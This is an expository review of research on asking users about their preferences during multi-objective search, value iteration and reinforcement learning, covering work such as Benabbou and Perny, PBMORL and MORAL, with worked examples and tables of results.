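Benabbou and Perny (2015), in *Incremental Weight Elicitation for Multiobjective State Space Search*, build on multi-objective A\*, a search method that extends partial paths one arc at a time. The standard version discards a partial path if another one to the same node Pareto-dominates it. Benabbou and Perny assume a weighted sum, which lets them discard more:

1. A partial path goes if, for all weights the user might have, some other partial path to the same node costs less.
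2. It also goes if, for all those weights, some complete path costs less than an optimistic estimate of the partial path's final cost.

The competing path can differ from one set of weights to another. The first rule works because any continuation from the node adds the same costs to every partial path that ends there.

Benabbou and Perny (2018) work through a small graph with six routes in *Interactive Resolution of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Incremental Elicitation*. In terms of the robot, three ways of reaching one junction use (5, 6), (8, 2) and (3, 7) in minutes and battery. Neither the second nor the third dominates the first, but the planner can discard the first because one of the others always has a lower weighted total. If w is the weight on minutes and 1 − w is the weight on battery, the totals are 6 − w, 2 + 6w and 7 − 4w. The second is lower than the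 first whenever w is below 4/7, and the third is lower than the first whenever w is above 1/3. Four of the six complete routes are Pareto-optimal, with values of (1, 8), (4, 7), (5, 4) and (9, 2). The planner keeps all of these except (4, 7), which doesn't have the lowest total under any weights.

Questions reduce the work further. Suppose the user's weight on minutes, w, is 0.6. The search completes the routes that cost (5, 4) and (1, 8) and asks the user to compare them. Their overall costs are 4.6 and 3.8, so the user picks (1, 8), which shows that w is at least 0.5. For any such w, every unfinished route will cost more than (1, 8), so the search ends after one question.

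### Why the search need not restart

Let W be the set of weights that fit the user's answers so far. The planner discards a partial path with cost vector y if, for every w in W, some competitor has a cost vector x such that w · x < w · y. A new answer can remove weights from W but never add any, so this condition still holds for every path already discarded. The search can therefore continue from where it was, and the smaller W may let the planner discard more paths.

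The planner may later discard the competing path that justified an earlier decision, but only if another path has an even lower cost. That path then replaces the discarded one in the argument. Each replacement has a lower cost than the one before and there are finitely many paths, so for any given weights the chain ends with a path that the planner keeps.

The argument also relies on the weighted sum. Suppose a user cares only about the larger of the two costs. A partial route that costs (3, 3) then looks better than one that costs (0, 4). But if the rest of the journey costs (4, 0), the totals are (7, 3) and (4, 4), and the second route is better. *Combining Preference Elicitation and Search in Multiobjective State-Space Graphs* (Benabbou and Perny, 2015) extends the approach to some non-linear functions. According to Benabbou and Perny's 2018 article, this takes more questions and more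 time than the linear version.

### What one wrong answer does

Shrinking W is safe only as long as the user's true weights remain in it. Suppose that in the six-route example the search completes (9, 2) before (1, 8), so the first question compares (5, 4) with (9, 2). The user with a weight of 0.6 on minutes should choose (5, 4), which has a weighted cost of 4.6 against 6.2, but chooses (9, 2) by mistake. The planner then restricts W to weights with w at most 1/3. It later discards (1, 8) because, for these weights, (1, 8) costs at least 5.67 and (9, 2) at most 4.33. It discards the remaining routes as well and recommends (9, 2) as provably optimal. For the user's true weights, that route costs 6.2, while the best route, (1, 8), costs 3.8.

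Nothing in the process reveals the mistake, because the planner asks only questions that the earlier answers leave open, and either reply is consistent with everything the user has said. Benabbou and Perny acknowledge that their users never get the opportunity to contradict themselves. They suggest regularly checking whether the estimated weights still match the user's preferences and revising them if not, but expect this to require significantly more questions and to be difficult to implement in problems of this kind.

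A repair also takes more computation than with a stored front, because the planner may have discarded the path the user wants and then has to search again. Developers could limit the repeated work by recording which answers justified discarding each path, but they would then have to store all the discarded paths.

### Saving hours or saving questions

Benabbou and Perny tested two ways of asking during the search. In the first, the planner asks before extending a path, until it is clear which partial path has the best estimated total cost. In the second, it asks only when a newly completed path leaves it unclear which complete path is best. They compared both with finding all the Pareto-optimal paths and then asking. All three methods used minimax regret to choose the questions. The graphs had 200 nodes and random costs, and simulated users with random weights answered every question correctly.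 The figures are averages over 30 runs:

| Objectives | Asking afterwards | Asking about estimates | Asking about complete paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 minutes, 3.7 questions | 0.5 minutes, 6.3 questions | 2.9 minutes, 3.5 questions |
| 3 | 1.3 minutes, 8.3 questions | 1.1 minutes, 12.5 questions | 25 minutes, 6.8 questions |
| 4 | 132 minutes, 12.5 questions | 1.5 minutes, 17.9 questions | 78 minutes, 10.2 questions |
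| 5 | 193 minutes, 23.5 questions | 2.2 minutes, 28.1 questions | 603 minutes, 13.1 questions |

With four or five objectives, asking about estimates was almost 90 times faster than asking afterwards, but required about five more questions. On graphs with 500 nodes and three objectives, asking about estimates took 5.8 minutes and 10.6 questions, while asking afterwards took 28.8 minutes and 11.5 questions.

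However, asking early doesn't by itself save computing time. Asking about complete paths needed the fewest questions, but it took longer than finding every Pareto-optimal path in every test except one. This is probably because checking a path against all remaining weights requires solving an optimization problem, while checking for Pareto dominance takes only a few numerical comparisons. If the planner asks too few questions at the start, it makes many slow checks that discard few paths.

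The faster method's questions are also harder to interpret, because the user compares optimistic estimates, which may not correspond to any real route. With the slower method, developers can show the user the actual paths, as Benabbou and Perny point out.

Finding every Pareto-optimal path is a weak baseline when utility is a weighted sum, because many of those paths are not the best choice under any weights. Benabbou and Perny (2017) made a fairer comparison in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, using decision trees that alternate the user's decisions with chance events and end in outcomes such as sums of money. The unknown is how much the user values each outcome. In each question, the user chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

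The planner works backward from the last decisions to the first. If it asks afterwards, it keeps every possibly optimal option at each decision and puts its questions once it has reached the start. If it asks along the way, it settles on one nearly optimal option at each decision before moving on. With the stricter of the two tolerances tested, the results were:

| Depth of the tree | Asking afterwards | Asking at each decision |
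|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 seconds, 8.9 questions | 0.2 seconds, 17.0 questions |
| 10 | 14 seconds, 10.9 questions | 0.4 seconds, 21.0 questions |
| 12 | 35 minutes, 12.2 questions | 1.2 seconds, 22.3 questions |
| 14 | unfinished after 5 hours | 4.6 seconds, 25.8 questions |
| 18 | unfinished after 5 hours | 68 seconds, 27.4 questions |

The trees of depth 18 have 2⁵¹¹ possible policies, so asking afterwards was infeasible. On the smaller trees, asking during planning took roughly twice as many questions as asking afterwards. One probable cause is that a planner working backward has to settle decisions in parts of the tree that the final policy never reaches. Another is that small errors can add up from one decision to the next, so the planner has to settle each decision more precisely than the final result requires.

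### Networks and assignments

The same approach works for other problems in which a planner assembles a solution piece by piece. One example is building a spanning tree, a set of links (such as cables between a company's offices) that connects every node of a network without forming a loop. With one objective, such as price, Prim's algorithm finds the cheapest tree by starting at one node and repeatedly adding the cheapest link to a node that is not yet connected. In Benabbou and Perny's version for several objectives, the planner asks the user questions at each step until one link is clearly good enough, then adds it, so it never has to store alternative trees.

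For networks of 100 nodes, this took an average of 2.8 questions with two objectives, 12.1 with four and 25.4 with six, at the looser of two tolerances. The size of the network often mattered much less than the number of objectives. With four objectives, the planner needed 11.8 questions for 25 nodes, about the same as for 100. Computation took 20 minutes for 100 nodes and six objectives. Benabbou and Perny note that research on computing all Pareto-optimal spanning trees had considered no more than two or three objectives.

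Assignment problems, such as giving each worker a different task, were harder. The planner repeatedly splits the possible assignments into those that include a particular pairing and those that don't. It discards a group if, for all remaining weights, the group's best member would be clearly worse than an assignment already found. It asks a question only when a new complete assignment leaves the best choice unclear. The hardest test, with five objectives, took 20.4 questions and nine hours of computing. Relaxing the tolerance reduced the questions to 15.7 but added 2.7 hours. With fewer answers, the planner must consider more possible weights and can discard less. Part of the extra time probably comes from the relaxed tolerance, since the planner has to keep any assignment that might fall within it.

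### Value iteration without known rewards

Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, introduced the method that Alizadeh and colleagues compared with their stored set. It assumes that the designers can rank the possible rewards but can't put numbers on them. Suppose each of the robot's actions has a bad, acceptable or good result. If a bad result counts as 0 and a good one as 1, the only unknown is v, the value of an acceptable result, which lies between 0 and 1. A policy's return vector gives the expected number of results of each kind, with later results discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the reward for that kind of result.

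Ordinary value iteration estimates the most reward the agent can collect from each state. All estimates start at zero. In each round, for every action in every state, the program adds the immediate reward to the discounted average estimate for the states that may follow. The highest total for each state becomes its new estimate. The estimates cover one action after the first round and two after the second, and the program stops when they hardly change.

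In interactive value iteration, the estimates are vectors, and the program compares two of them like this:

1. It checks whether one vector has at least as many good results as the other, and also at least as many that are acceptable or better. If so, that vector is at least as good whatever v is.
2. If not, it checks whether one of them is at least as good for every v that fits the earlier answers.
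3. If neither check settles the matter, it asks the user.

For example, the user may have to say whether one good and one bad result are better than two acceptable ones, which shows whether v is below or above 0.5. Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but that can still be a lot of questions. In tests in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015), the original method needed between 120 and 190 questions on average for three kinds of problem.

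### Questions that don't affect the policy

Many of these questions have no effect on the final policy. Suppose the first action leads to one good and one bad result, the second to two acceptable ones, and the third to one good and one acceptable. The original method compares the first two actions as soon as it has evaluated them, which requires asking the user about v. It then finds that the third action is at least as good as both, whatever v is. The user's answer wasn't needed for this choice, though it narrows the range for v and may settle a later comparison.

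The first few rounds produce more unnecessary questions than later ones because their estimates cover only the next few actions. The user may have to choose between two short-term results in a state where the long-term choice is obvious, even though later rounds will replace those estimates.

Gilbert and colleagues made three changes. First, the program calculates the vectors for all actions before asking any questions, and removes those that can't be best. Second, it asks the most informative question first. The best selection method they found draws 5,000 possible sets of reward values at random and picks the question that divides them most evenly. Third, the program allows small errors at the start. In round t, it drops a vector if doing so could lose at most e⁻ᵗ in value, which is 0.37 in the first round and less than 0.01 by the fifth.

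| Average number of questions | Original | Calculating all actions first | Also choosing the order | Also tolerating early errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating server capacity | 189 | 109 | 87 | 66 |
| Assisting people with dementia | 170 | 115 | 78 | 71 |
| Random problems with 300 states | about 120 | about 85 | about 55 | about 40 |

The three changes together removed between 58% and 67% of the questions. For comparison, Regan and Boutilier's planner needed about 60 questions in a similar version of the dementia task, though those questions may be harder to answer. In the random problems, the number of questions depended much more on the number of reward levels than on the number of states.

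### Errors in value iteration

Tolerating errors at the start is less risky in value iteration than in path search, which never returns to a path it has discarded. Value iteration recalculates every action in every round, so later rounds can correct a poor choice made in the second. They can't correct a wrong answer from the user, however, because each answer restricts the reward values in every round after it.

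Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, treat the user's answers as unreliable evidence about the reward values. Their program estimates the values that make those answers most probable, using the same kind of formula that PReF uses for language models. It asks the user only when the estimate is too uncertain to predict the answer. Because the method uses Q-learning, it works without a known model of the environment. In tests, the loss compared with learning from the true rewards was below 1%.

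The program still referred between 8% and 20% of its comparisons to the user. Each test had 100,000 learning steps with at least one comparison per step, which implies thousands of questions, more than any real user would answer.

### How long a question can wait

Within one round of value iteration, postponing a question adds almost no computation, because the program has to calculate a vector for every action in every state anyway. In path search, waiting multiplies the work because every undecided partial path leads to several longer ones.

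The same growth appears in value iteration when the program delays questions for more than one round. In a preliminary test, Gilbert and colleagues delayed questions for three rounds and needed only about 25 for random problems with 50 states, but they warn that the number of vectors can easily explode. In these problems, each action can lead to five states. If each of those states has two undecided vectors, the action has 2⁵ = 32 possible vectors in the next round, and a state with five actions has 160 before the program removes any.

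## Questions during deep reinforcement learning: the PBMORL experiments

Exact planners can question the user early because they can calculate the outcome of each option. An agent that learns by trial and error has little useful to show the user at first, because all its policies still perform poorly. Developers who want to question users during deep reinforcement learning must therefore decide how much training to do before the first question, and how much each answer should influence the remaining training.

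Li and Guo developed a method for this called preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning (PBMORL). Their 2024 preprint, which also uses the name CBOB, contains detailed results with simulated users. A later version, published in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, adds an experiment with human preferences.

### The training loop

PBMORL trains a group of policies side by side, each for a different weighted sum of the objectives:

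1. In the seeding phase, the program trains policies for evenly spaced weights, 6 of them for two objectives and 21 for three. It asks no questions.
2. It picks two stored policies, neither of which is dominated by another, and asks the user which is better. It can draw the pair at random or take the two policies that score highest on a measure of how informative they are.
3. It updates its estimate of the user's utility function.
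4. It ranks the stored policies by this estimate and shifts the weights toward those of the best ones.
5. It trains the policies further under the new weights, then returns to step 2.

In steps 1 and 5, Li and Guo train with a multi-objective version of PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy through many small changes.

Most of the experiments use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each run has 8 million simulation steps, including 400,000 for seeding, and the user answers 40 questions. If the questions are evenly spaced, about 190,000 training steps pass between questions. In another task, managing electricity for a group of small power grids, seeding takes only 40,000 of 4 million steps.

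### Estimating utility from comparisons

PBMORL models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a few observations and shows how uncertain the estimate is at each point. Here the function maps a policy's return vector to its utility. The method assumes that policies with similar returns have similar utilities, but not that utility is a weighted sum of the returns. So if the hospital ward prefers Sprint to Crawl, the estimated utility rises for Sprint and also for a policy with similar returns that the ward has never seen, which makes 37 deliveries on 75 points of battery.

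The answers may contain mistakes. With estimated utilities u₁ and u₂, the model gives the probability that the user prefers the first policy as

P = Φ( (u₁ − u₂) / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two utilities are the same. The formula corresponds to a user who misjudges each utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A policy that is better by 1 then wins 76% of the time, and one that is better by 2 wins 92% of the time. The program looks for a smooth utility function that makes the recorded answers probable.

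To rank the policies, the program adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = μ + βσ

Here μ is the estimated utility, σ is the uncertainty and β is a positive number that the developers choose. With β = 1, a policy with an estimate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.6 ranks above one with an estimate of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1, because it might be much better.

### Shifting the weights

The program fills 80% of the places in the next round with the highest-ranked policies, which keep their weights. For the other 20%, it creates new, evenly spaced weights and moves each one partway toward the nearest weights in the top group. It then draws some of these at random and pairs them with policies from the top group, so training for the new weights starts from a policy that already works.

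Suppose the policies in the top group all have weights on speed between 0.8 and 1, and the program moves each new weight halfway toward the nearest weight in that group. A new weight of 0.2 becomes 0.5. If the policy trained at 0.5 then scores well, it joins the top group, and in the next round a new weight of 0.2 moves only to 0.35. PBMORL can therefore gradually return to a region it left because of a wrong answer, though returning takes training steps. The path-search planners in the previous section can't return to such a region.

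Li and Guo added the 20% because training got stuck in local optima without it. They compared four settings on three robots:

| Share of new weights | Best speed score, Walker2d | Best speed score, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,388 | 2,459 |
| 20% | 1,952 | 2,459 |
| 50% | 1,377 | 2,450 |
| 80% | 1,487 | 2,449 |

Walker2d is a two-legged robot, and HalfCheetah is a running robot. The scores are total rewards, so higher is better. The setting hardly matters on HalfCheetah and makes only small differences on Swimmer, the third robot. On Walker2d, 20% is clearly best, but 80% does better than 50%, so the results don't form a simple pattern.

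The training uses weighted sums, even though the utility model doesn't. In the hospital example, the model could represent a ward that likes Steady best, but no weights would lead the training to Steady. Li and Guo also tried a version of the seeding phase that can find policies like Steady, based on an older form of the Tchebycheff function mentioned earlier. Its results were close to the standard version's. Li and Guo attribute this to the convex fronts of their test problems.

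### Why the first question waits

Li and Guo start with a seeding phase because early policies are far from the front and comparisons between them can mislead. They base this on preliminary experiments, for which they give no data.

For example, a humanoid robot learning to run may fall after two steps, while one learning to save energy shuffles along slowly and gets further. A user who wants speed would choose the shuffling robot because it is faster at this stage. The program would then move the weights toward saving energy, although training for speed would eventually produce the faster robot.

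The user in this example does prefer the outcome they chose, and the error comes from inferring weights from that choice. PBMORL partly avoids this error because its utility model describes outcomes, and an answer about outcomes stays valid as training continues. But the model has to predict the utility of much better policies from comparisons among bad ones, and a Gaussian process's predictions are very uncertain far from its data. Early questions may therefore waste the user's time even when they do no harm.

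A real user, like the nurse in the earlier example, might also reject a promising policy because it looks clumsy. The simulated users in the preprint couldn't do this, because their preferences depended only on the returns.

The seeding phase reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. On the robot tasks, it takes up 5% of training. If six policies share those steps equally, each has trained for about 67,000 steps when the user sees the first pair, whereas a sixth of the whole training budget is 1.3 million steps. About half of the questions come before the midpoint of training. None of the preprint's six follow-up experiments varies the length of the seeding phase, so they don't show whether 5% is enough or whether later questions would be better.

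Heo et al. (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn of a related problem when learning a single reward from comparisons. Choosing questions to suit the current policy can make the model overfit to early feedback, so their program sometimes resets its reward estimate. PBMORL keeps every earlier comparison in the data for its utility model.

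The user may also see no difference between the two policies. *DAPPER* (2025), which trains four-legged robots, attributes this to drawing all the examples from one policy, whose successive versions behave alike because each is a small update of the last. It instead trains separate policies and picks pairs that people can easily tell apart. PBMORL's policies start out varied because they have different weights, but the pairs probably become harder to judge as the weights move closer together.

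### Comparison with learning the front first

Li and Guo compared PBMORL with two methods that learn a front without any preferences. The older one, RA, trains a separate policy for each of several weighted sums of the objectives. *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other, PGMORL, which improves many policies in parallel and predicts which directions of training will extend the front most. Xu and colleagues also designed the seven robot tasks that Li and Guo used. All the methods ran for the same number of steps, and Li and Guo averaged the results over 10 runs.

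In these tests, the simulated user wants a return of 10,000 on one objective, more than any method achieved, and doesn't care about the others. Li and Guo measure the distance between this target and the best policy found, in thousands. When the user wanted the humanoid to run fast, the distance was 2.36 for PBMORL, 3.80 for PGMORL and 4.72 for RA. A distance of 2.36 corresponds to a return of about 7,640. The table converts some of the other distances in the same way:

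| Robot and objective | PBMORL | PGMORL | RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, speed | 7,638 | 6,204 | 5,281 |
| Ant, sideways speed | 2,363 | 1,958 | 1,713 |
| Hopper, jumping height | 5,413 | 3,840 | 5,097 |
| Walker2d, speed | 1,952 | 1,811 | 1,703 |
| Walker2d, saving energy | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,498 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 2,459 | 2,446 | 2,458 |

The original distances make some gaps look smaller than they are. For Walker2d's speed, the distances are 8.05 and 8.19, but PBMORL's return is 8% higher than PGMORL's. Across all 15 combinations of robot and objective, PBMORL's best return exceeded the better rival's by more than 20% in two and by 2% to 10% in eight. In the other five, the difference was less than 1%. Four of those five concern saving energy, where every method scores about 150 with Swimmer and about 2,500 with the other three robots. These are probably the maximum scores, in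 which case questions couldn't have improved the results.

On the power-grid task, PBMORL came closer to the user's target than MOIA, an evolutionary algorithm designed for that problem. The distances were 1.15 for PBMORL and 1.85 for MOIA on the first objective, 0.00 and 1.00 on the second, and 0.03 and 0.06 on the third. This comparison provides little evidence about when to ask users, because the two methods search in completely different ways.

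### Where the advantage comes from

If a user wants only one objective, a front learner with evenly spaced weights will have a policy trained for that user, because one of its settings puts all the weight on that objective. But that policy gets only part of the training. If six policies share the 8 million steps equally, each gets about 1.3 million, while PBMORL can devote most of its steps to policies near the end of the front this user wants.

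This would explain why the results differ so much between robots. HalfCheetah has six continuous controls, and its state is described by 17 numbers. If it can learn to run in a sixth of the training steps, further training adds little. The humanoid has 17 controls and a state of 376 numbers, so its policies may still be improving when training ends. Asking during training would then help most on tasks where the developers have too few steps to train every policy properly.

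A user with a more balanced preference might gain more or less than this. The stored front could lack the exact tradeoff they want, which would favor PBMORL, but the program would also have to find it from their answers. Li and Guo simulated users who lean toward one objective by about 70% to 30%, and plotted the resulting policies without reporting distances. The plots mostly show the intended lean, but on the ant robot the policies moved too far toward the less important objective.

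PGMORL and RA are also no longer the strongest front learners. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher hypervolume than earlier methods on seven robot control tasks, with far fewer simulator steps. Chen et al. (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report better performance and data efficiency than earlier methods across many tasks. A front learner that needs fewer steps per policy would reduce PBMORL's advantage at the same budget.

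Li and Guo put more emphasis on a second measure, the average distance from the target across all the policies a method returns. On HalfCheetah's speed objective, where the best policies were almost equal, the averages were 7.54 for PBMORL and 8.58 for both rivals. However, this measure favors any method whose policies are close together. In the quarter-circle example, the nine-policy front contains the perfect policy for a user who cares only about the first return, yet the average first return across the set is 0.62. Nine copies of that policy would average 1 but be no more useful to this user, who deploys only one. The average partly reflects the work of looking through a long list, but the user in the example needs at most four comparisons to choose from nine policies.

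### The argument against asking before training

Li and Guo conclude that asking during training works better than asking before it. Their evidence is a comparison with four other methods that use preferences. However, only one of the four receives the preference before training:

| Method | When the preference enters | Humanoid, speed | Ant, forward speed | HalfCheetah, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
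| PBMORL | During training | 7,638 | 2,291 | 2,459 |
| MORAL | During training | 4,401 | 1,074 | 2,455 |
| MOMPO | Before training | 708 | 1,090 | 2,047 |
| META-MORL | After training, with fine-tuning | 1,321 | 1,645 | 2,248 |
| MORL-Adaptation | After training | 446 | 314 | 1,257 |
| PGMORL | After training | 6,204 | 1,617 | 2,446 |
| RA | After training | 5,281 | 2,205 | 2,458 |

MOMPO learns a separate preference over actions for each objective and combines them, using settings that control each objective's influence. META-MORL trains a starting policy that developers can quickly fine-tune for any weights. MORL-Adaptation is envelope Q-learning, the weight-conditioned method described earlier. MORAL first learns its objectives from demonstrations and then collects comparisons during training, as PBMORL does.

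Methods with the same timing performed differently, so timing did not determine these results. On the humanoid, one of the three best methods asks during training and the other two ask afterwards. Across the 15 combinations of robot and objective, PGMORL did better than MORAL in nine and worse in three, although only MORAL had the user's answers to guide it. PGMORL also did better than MOMPO in 12 of the 15.

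Asking early is an especially unlikely explanation for MOMPO's poor results, because the simulated user wants only one objective, which is about the easiest preference to state in advance. MOMPO's humanoid reached less than a tenth of PBMORL's return, which suggests that MOMPO's training algorithm was a poor fit for the task. Envelope Q-learning may also have been a poor fit, because it estimates a value for each action on a list, while these robots have continuous controls.

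A fairer test of asking before training would run PPO for all 8 million steps with all the weight on the objective the user wants. This takes no questions and doesn't divide the training among several policies. If it matched or beat PBMORL, these users would have gained nothing from the 40 questions.

Li and Guo also argue that people can't easily choose suitable weights for an unfamiliar problem. In their plots, the weights a user would state in advance always fell outside the region of interest that PBMORL found, which they take as a sign of this difficulty. But if the user wants only speed, putting all the weight on speed is correct by definition, and perfect training would produce the fastest policy. If other weights gave a faster one, the likely reason is that training for speed alone got stuck. For example, a small weight on saving energy might discourage the wild movements that make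 a robot fall. This still favors comparing outcomes, since the user doesn't have to know which weights make training succeed. It would also favor asking after training, when the user can compare outcomes too.

Zeng tested the timing more directly by counting the learning steps that an interactive method and non-interactive ones needed to reach a simulated user's preferred policy. The interactive method tended to need fewer steps, and it found many policies in the user's region of interest. This agrees with PBMORL's results on the harder robots, but both studies used simulated users.

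### The same questions with a different utility model

Another of Li and Guo's experiments changes only how the program learns from the answers, which makes it easier to interpret. They replaced the Gaussian process with a ranking support vector machine, an older method for learning an order from comparisons, and with a method that estimates the user's weights. All three versions ask one question per round of training:

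| Robot and objective | Gaussian process | Ranking machine | Estimated weights | PGMORL, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, speed | 7,638 | 3,676 | 764 | 6,204 |
| Hopper, speed | 3,779 | 434 | 579 | 3,256 |
| Walker2d, speed | 1,952 | 1,364 | 1,391 | 1,811 |
| Ant, forward speed | 2,291 | 1,667 | 2,254 | 1,617 |
| Hopper with three objectives, speed | 3,980 | 4,019 | 3,142 | 3,831 |

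In the first three rows, both of the other versions did worse than learning the front with no questions. Asking early is risky because the answers steer the training, so a program that misinterprets them also trains the wrong policies. With a stored front, the right policy would still be in it.

Li and Guo conclude that learning which weights the user prefers is less reliable than learning which outcomes they prefer. Half-trained policies may be one reason, since the weights that seem to give the most speed early in training may not do so at the end, whereas the user's preference for speed stays the same. However, the figures for this experiment contain at least one error. For the version with estimated weights, when the user wants the hopper to jump high, the best policy is listed as further from the target than the average policy, which is impossible. The differences on the humanoid are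 too large for a small error of this kind to explain.

### Ten, twenty or forty questions

Li and Guo also ran PBMORL with 10 and 20 questions. Asking 40 questions did not significantly improve the results over asking 20. Reducing the number to 10 made the results significantly worse on some tasks, such as saving energy with Walker2d, but not on others, such as saving energy with HalfCheetah.

Ten correct answers should be plenty to discover that a user wants only one of two objectives. Training with 10 questions may perform worse because each round includes one question, so fewer questions also mean fewer adjustments to the weights. If the rounds divide the training equally, the program adjusts the weights every 190,000 steps with 40 questions and every 760,000 with 10. Developers could test this explanation by adjusting the weights several times after each answer, using the same utility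 estimate. If this restored the performance, the user could answer 10 questions instead of 40.

PGMORL reached the apparent maximum for Walker2d's energy objective with no questions to the user. Asking a few questions during training may therefore be worse than asking none on a task where every method can learn the desired policy within the budget.

Even 20 questions is a lot for some users, such as the people with limited mobility in the route-planning study. The questions are also spread over the whole training run, and PBMORL assumes that the user's preferences don't change during that time. Li and Guo mention detecting such changes as future work. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao et al., 2026) studies agents that update their estimate of what matters when circumstances change. After such changes, these agents outperformed agents with fixed weights in queueing, maze and continuous-control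 tasks.

### People judging a running robot

The ICML version tests PBMORL with human preferences on a simulated four-legged robot. People compared pairs of behaviors, and PBMORL used their choices to guide training. Li and Guo report that the robot learned to run like a dog, and that its movements were more natural, used less energy and matched human preferences better than those from existing methods. On the MuJoCo and power-grid tasks, the ICML version compares PBMORL with eight other algorithms, one more than in the preprint.

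This result goes beyond the simulated tests by showing that people can give useful answers about policies during training. It doesn't show whether their answers would have been better afterwards. To find out, researchers could train a front with the same number of steps, let the same people choose from it, and ask them to compare their choice with PBMORL's robot without knowing which is which.

People may also judge the robot on qualities that none of the objectives measures. Someone who prefers a doglike gait may be responding to the rhythm of the legs or the posture of the back. The utility model in the preprint takes only the return vector as input, so it can learn to favor natural movement only if such movement tends to produce different returns, for instance by saving energy. If two gaits have the same returns and only one looks like a running dog, the model gives them the same utility,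 however many comparisons the person answers.

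## When the objectives themselves must be learned from people

PBMORL can't learn to favor a doglike gait unless that gait affects the score on at least one of its objectives. If developers can't write a reward for everything that matters, they have to learn the rewards from people, as well as the tradeoff between them. They then have to decide when to ask what each objective means and when to ask how much it should count. MORAL, a comparison method in Li and Guo's tests, learns the objectives first and asks about the tradeoff during training. A newer system, LEMUR, asks about the objectives during training and about the tradeoff afterwards.

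### MORAL: objectives first, weights during training

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) starts with recordings of several experts, each performing the task in their own way. It infers one reward function per expert with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that imitates the expert, and the other learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. The reward comes from the second network's judgments, so an action scores highly if it looks like something the expert would do. Developers can add hand-written rewards. The resulting reward vector then stays fixed.

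Next, a single policy trains while one user answers comparisons. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which starts out uniform, and repeats three steps:

1. It trains the policy for a while on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average weights under the current distribution.
2. It shows the user two recordings of the agent's behavior and asks which is better.
3. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a user with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

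The user chooses the first recording with probability σ(d), the formula that PReF uses, where d is the first recording's weighted reward minus the second's. Suppose there are two rewards, and the weight on the first is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, each equally likely. The first recording scores (2, 0) and the second (0, 2). Users with these weights would choose the first recording 77%, 50% and 23% of the time. If the user chooses it, the probabilities of the three weights become 51%, 33% and 15%, and the average weight rises from 0.5 to 0.61. A wrong answer would move the average the other way, but later answers could outweigh it, which they can't do in the path-search planners described earlier.

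The size of the rewards determines how far one answer moves the weights. If the scores in the example were ten times as large, the same answer would practically rule out the weight of 0.2. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide the reward learned from each expert by the total that the policy imitating that expert collects.

### Only current behavior is available for comparison

To choose a question, the program estimates the probability P that the user will pick the first recording, averaged over the current distribution. It scores each pair of recordings by the smaller of P and 1 − P. The pair in the example gets the maximum score of 0.5, because the program can't predict the answer. A pair whose recordings scored (2, 2) and (0, 0) gets only 0.12, because users with any of the three weights would probably choose the first.

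Taken literally, this rule would also give 0.5 to two identical recordings, even though asking someone to compare them would be useless. An appendix to the preprint of *MORAL* (2022) replaces σ(d) with a simpler formula, the smaller of 1 and eᵈ, when estimating the weights. If the program also uses this formula to choose questions, identical recordings score 0.

Because the program can't search through every possible behavior, it samples pairs from the episodes that the agent runs during training and keeps the best pair found since the last question. The user can therefore compare only behaviors that the current policy produces. If the hospital robot already crawls in every episode, no pair will include a fast shift, and the user can't express a preference for speed. The weights are then unlikely to change much, and the robot continues to crawl.

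Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this can trap the method in a local optimum. They reward the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions, and they suggest a separate exploration policy for tasks where rewards are rare.

In their tests, the choice of pairs strongly affected the mismatch between the mix of results a simulated user wanted and the mix the policy produced. When the program chose the pairs, asking more questions reduced the mismatch, but with random pairs the mismatch was larger after 50 questions than after 25. Making 10% of the answers random sharply increased the mismatch, although pairs chosen by the program with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random pairs with perfect answers.

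### What MORAL achieved with 25 questions

The first test, Emergency, takes place on a grid of 36 squares, with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A handwritten reward gives the agent points for time spent at the extinguisher. The agent learns a second reward, for rescuing people, from 50 demonstrations by another trained agent. The simulated user prefers the recording in which the agent saves more people and uses time at the extinguisher only to break ties.

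Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a method that learns a single reward from comparisons:

| Method | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher, out of 75 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40 | 25 |
| Single learned reward | 5.62 | 12 | 1,000 |

After only 10 questions, MORAL's agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time on the fire. The table overstates how many fewer questions MORAL needs, because MORAL had demonstrations and a handwritten reward, which the other method lacked.

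The researchers also trained policies for a range of fixed weights to find the convex part of the front. MORAL's final policy lay close to it, at the tradeoff the user wanted. This shows that MORAL can find one good tradeoff without first learning the others, but the researchers compared only the quality of the policies, not the training they required. The user's rule in this test, people first and then the fire, would also have been easy to state before training.

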